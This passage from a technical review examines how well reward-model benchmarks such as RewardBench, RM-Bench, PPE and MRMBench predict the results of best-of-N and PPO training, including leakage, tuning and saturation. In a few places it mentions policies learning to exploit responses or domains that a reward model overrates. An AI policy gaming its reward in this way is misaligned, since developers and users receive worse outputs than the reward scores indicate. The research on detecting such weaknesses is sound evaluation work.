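For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint from several training settings. A policy that improved and then collapsed would therefore look as good as one that kept its gains, even though tests on rare cases are partly meant to predict such a collapse.

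### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin and colleagues found that low reward variance slows training, which may explain why a reward model can be good for best-of-N but poor for training. Reward variance is the spread of a reward model's scores over a given policy's responses. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses.

Suppose a policy gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.000025 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. Under the cube-root bound that Razin and colleagues proved, the lower limit on training time is about 19 times as high for the first model, other things being equal. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would raise its variance a hundredfold,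 so the models' scores must be on a common scale before their variances are compared.

They also studied a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. They proved that training it with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses. A reward model would have that accuracy if it placed one response correctly and reversed the order of all the others. Scoring one good response far above the rest can be enough for training, but the order of responses the policy never writes counts equally toward accuracy.

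The variance of a reward model's scores depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Low variance doesn't hurt best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Low variance on Tulu's responses could therefore explain why the three Llama-based models did very well in best-of-16 and badly in PPO. Measuring their variance would test this explanation. The policy may also have quickly found responses that these models overrate.

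If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all of a policy's responses to a prompt, the reward for that prompt has almost no effect on training. The policy could therefore keep performing poorly on a rare slice of prompts even if the reward model ranked every test pair in that slice correctly. Evaluators can check for this by sampling the policy's own responses to the rare prompts and reporting the spread of their scores alongside the accuracy.

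Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward.

### Human votes on nine policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with different reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine popular reward models each scored all the responses. For each reward model, the top-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen one, and a response from a random rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the Llama model on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes in six days.

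The table shows five of the nine reward models. The benchmark scores come from *Think Twice* (2025), which introduces a newer reward model and compares it with these. The last column is a rating based on the votes. The untrained Llama model had a rating of 1178.

| Reward model | *RewardBench* | *RM-Bench* | *RMB* | Rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 1173 |
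| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 1172 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 1204 |

The model with the lowest scores on both *RewardBench* and the harder *RM-Bench* produced the best policy of the five. The other four policies were no better than the untrained model. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between *RewardBench* scores and the votes across their nine reward models.

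Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did much better: the team reports a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. PPE has 16,038 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which programs can mark as correct or incorrect. Plain accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was the best predictor, while measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no predictive value.

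With nine reward models, the approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The team also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the best of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. The training prompts, human-labelled pairs and final votes came mostly from Chatbot Arena, so the 0.77 applies to a case where the benchmark closely matches the use.

One of their results supports examining a reward model's weak spots. They put its scores in six categories, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale and predicted the votes from a low score among the six instead of the average. The correlation peaked at 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a survey, cites a similar finding as a reason to design leaderboards that look for shortcomings. But nine reward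 models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77, and categories with thousands of prompts don't test rare preferences.

An overall rating can also hide a failure on one kind of task. InternLM2-7B picked the correct program in 44% of pairs on the MBPP+ programming problems, which is worse than guessing. Its policy still had the third-highest rating of the nine. Voters sent all sorts of prompts, so the overall rating could easily fail to show a decline in coding performance.

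### Predicting results on one kind of task

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy on one category of prompts predicts results on the same category. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, each after reversing a different share of the training labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gives 90 combinations. For each, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

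(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average true reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised on the imperfect copy and π\* is the policy optimised on the true reward. If J is 1.0 for π₀, 2.5 for π and 3.0 for π\*, then π achieves 75% of the possible gain.

Accuracy on *RewardBench* prompts had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The next table breaks this down for two categories of outcome.

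| Accuracy measured on | Math results, best-of-N | Math results, PPO | Code results, best-of-N | Code results, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Chat Hard | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Code | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Safety | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

With best-of-N, a reward model's accuracy on mathematics best predicted results on mathematics, while its accuracy on the other four categories predicted them poorly. This supports testing reward models directly on the slices of interest. With PPO, however, accuracy on mathematics was the worst predictor of results on mathematics. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO. For instance, a reward model's mistakes on chat may change how the policy writes on all kinds of prompt.

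The reward models in this experiment differ only in how many labels the team reversed at random. None has a specific blind spot, such as GRM-Llama3.2-3B's preference for legal answers without caveats, and a blind spot might affect training differently from random noise. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found stronger links using MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models' internal representations instead of their rankings. The team freezes the reward model and trains a simple classifier on its internal representation of a prompt and response. The classifier predicts a human-assigned label for one of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. High accuracy means the representation contains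 information about that quality.

To validate MRMBench, researchers trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO and measured how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's on each of six qualities. For all six, these win rates had a correlation above 0.8 with MRMBench scores.

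With ten models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. More training data probably improves both the representation and the policy, so any measure that rises with the amount of data would do well in this test. A probe also doesn't show how the reward model uses the information. A model whose representation perfectly separated harmful from harmless responses would do very well on the harmlessness task, even if it gave the harmful ones high scores.

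The design does have one advantage over the best-of-16 experiment, in that each benchmark score has a matching outcome. The team tested harmlessness with XSTest, a set of safety prompts, and the other five qualities with general requests.

Huo and colleagues also ran PPO while skipping responses whose representations were far from every group of labelled examples. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting policy, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. This suggests that the reward model's scores were less reliable on unfamiliar responses. The policy learns nothing from skipped responses, so the method wouldn't help a developer who wants good behaviour on rare requests.

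### Why common tasks can't validate a test of rare ones

In the best-of-16 experiment, scores for Focus (answering the actual question) and Ties (treating equally correct answers alike) correlated less strongly with the outcomes than scores for the other four domains of *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues explain that none of the seven outcome tests directly measures these two skills, which they say can still be valuable.

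The explanation is plausible. Each outcome test grades a single response, so a reward model that always picks "red" when asked for a colour of the rainbow gets full marks. The bias that Ties is designed to detect therefore doesn't lower its score. Similarly, most of the 16 responses to an ordinary prompt probably address the right question, so the skill that Focus measures is of little use.

If the outcomes never include the skill a test measures, a weak correlation with them doesn't refute the test, but the same defence would work for a test that measures nothing useful. A strong correlation wouldn't confirm the test's value either, because better reward models tend to do better at everything. For example, accuracy on Welsh property law might predict results in school mathematics simply because larger models are better at both. A developer would still not know whether it predicts the quality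 of answers about Welsh property law.

Noise alone can also make correlations weak on small slices. Suppose reward models' true accuracies on a slice have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the slice has 100 cases and accuracy is about 75%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the outcomes are equally noisy, a true correlation of 0.87 will appear as about 0.5. Ties has only 102 cases, so noise could account for some of its weak result.

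### A validation that could work for rare cases

A useful validation would be to optimise against each reward model and then measure the outputs on the same rare slices that the benchmark tests.

1. The evaluators choose the slices and outcome measures in advance, and divide each slice's prompts into one set for the benchmark and another for the outcomes.
2. They collect reward models that have similar overall accuracy but differ on the slices.
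3. They use each reward model for best-of-N at several values of N and train policies with it, using several random seeds. Rare prompts appear in the training mix about as often as they would in use.
4. They keep the outputs from several stages of training, including late ones, so that a collapse is visible.
5. Judges who had no part in training the reward models grade the outputs on the rare prompts, without knowing which reward model produced which output.

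Evaluation is more likely to reveal a reward model's failures if the judges are independent of the labellers who trained it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually judge a trained policy by human approval, the same signal that trained the reward model, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. If ordinary labellers approve of legal answers with invented citations, the reward model will learn to favour such answers, the policy will learn to produce them, and similar labellers will then rate the policy highly. A lawyer who looks up the citations would find the invented ones. Another language model is a weaker safeguard if it favours fluent text as the labellers do.

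The analysis has to separate skill on the slice from general quality. Let x be accuracy on the slice, y the quality of the outputs on the slice and z overall accuracy. The partial correlation between x and y, which removes the part that z explains, is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose slice accuracy and slice quality have a correlation of 0.6, and their correlations with overall accuracy are 0.8 and 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so slice accuracy doesn't help predict slice quality once overall accuracy is known.

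Detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 30 reward models. Training policies against them with three seeds each takes 90 runs. Grading one response from each policy to each of 200 rare prompts would mean reading 18,000 responses, many of which would need an expert. Best-of-N takes much less work because all the reward models can choose from the same pool of responses. With 200 prompts and 30 reward models, there are at most 6,000 responses to grade for each N, and fewer in practice because the models will often pick the same one.

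When rare prompts are scarce, evaluators can also get more from each one by collecting more responses to it. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of responses in the test set, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. Going from two to five responses per prompt modestly raised the correlation between accuracy and results, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they fixed the labelling budget instead, the extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

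### Leakage, tuning and saturation

Even a well-validated benchmark can stop predicting results once developers have it, because leaked test prompts inflate a reward model's score. Leaks can also distort the validation if the benchmark reuses prompts from the outcome tests. A reward model trained on those prompts will do well on both, and the correlation between the two will be too high. Malik and colleagues used mostly unreleased prompts for this reason.

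A developer can overfit to a benchmark without training on its text, by using its scores to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model that are all 90% accurate, and keeps the one with the highest score on 2,985 pairs. If the versions' errors are independent, that score will be about 1 point too high on average. On a slice of 100 pairs, the highest score will be nearly 6 points too high on average, so scores on rare slices become unreliable fastest when developers use them to select versions.

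There is some evidence that developers have tuned reward models to the original *RewardBench*. Malik and colleagues found that scores on *RewardBench* and *RewardBench 2* agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, and they interpret this as possible "metric capture".

Their table also compares three reward models built on Tulu 3 8B SFT with identical training settings. Two were trained on Tulu's own preference data and one on Skywork's, a collection of 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. Many strong reward models have used the Skywork collection.

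| Measure | Tulu data | Skywork data |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | 78.7–78.8 | 87.1 |
| *RewardBench 2* | 58.9–60.0 | 65.8 |
| *RM-Bench* | 66.9–67.3 | 66.1 |
| PPE, human preferences | 63.4–63.5 | 61.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 58.8–60.8 | 59.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 53.0–53.6 | 49.2 |
| After PPO | 59.5–60.3 | 58.5 |

Skywork's data raised the *RewardBench* score by more than 8 points but not the scores on *RM-Bench* or PPE, and the outputs got worse. Overlap between Skywork's data and *RewardBench* could explain this pattern, but copied prompts are unlikely to explain why the *RewardBench 2* score also rose by about 6 points. In the team's wider experiments, Skywork's data helped mainly with Focus and Safety and hurt Factuality. Part of the *RewardBench* gain may therefore come from training on similar kinds of comparison, without any shared text. Searching the training data for *RewardBench*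 prompts would show how much of the gain comes from each source.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the table in a later version of the *RewardBench 2* paper, with a score of 84.1. Some of its lead may come from matching wrong labels, since it agreed with unusually many suspect labels in Land and Bikel's audit.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mean little. A *RewardBench* score of 93.8 is about 6 points below the maximum, and Land and Bikel flagged about 4% of that benchmark's labels. *RewardBench 2* is approaching saturation on Focus and Safety, where the top scores are 98.4 and 96.9. A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily separate models better. The five models in the earlier table score much lower on *RM-Bench* than on *RewardBench*, but their scores span only 3.0 points on *RM-Bench*, compared with 6.2 on *RewardBench*.

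### Private and renewed test sets

Keeping test cases private prevents most leakage, and replacing them regularly limits the damage from tuning. Frick and colleagues designed PPE so that they can collect new pairs from Chatbot Arena at any time, which also keeps the prompts and responses up to date.

Rare cases make renewing a benchmark much more expensive, because each new edition requires paying again to find fresh ones and have experts label them. The team started with 50,000 votes and ended up with 16,038 usable pairs from 6,120 people. A type of request that makes up 1% of those pairs would have about 160 examples, and one that makes up 0.1% would have about 16. The team also removed conversations that a moderation tool had flagged as harmful, so some safety cases would never appear.

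Private sets have other drawbacks. Outsiders can't audit their labels the way Land and Bikel audited those of public benchmarks. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the developer the prompts. Repeated scoring also reveals information about the test, so a developer who submits 20 versions and keeps the best is tuning to it without seeing it. Limiting submissions would help with this. Publishing each set after retiring it would let others check the labels, but only after people had relied on the scores.

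Evaluators can also use new editions to detect tuning. They can test reward models released before the old set, and models released after it, on both the old set and the new one. If accuracy drops much more from the old set to the new one for the later models than for the earlier ones, the later models' developers probably trained on the old set or tuned to it.
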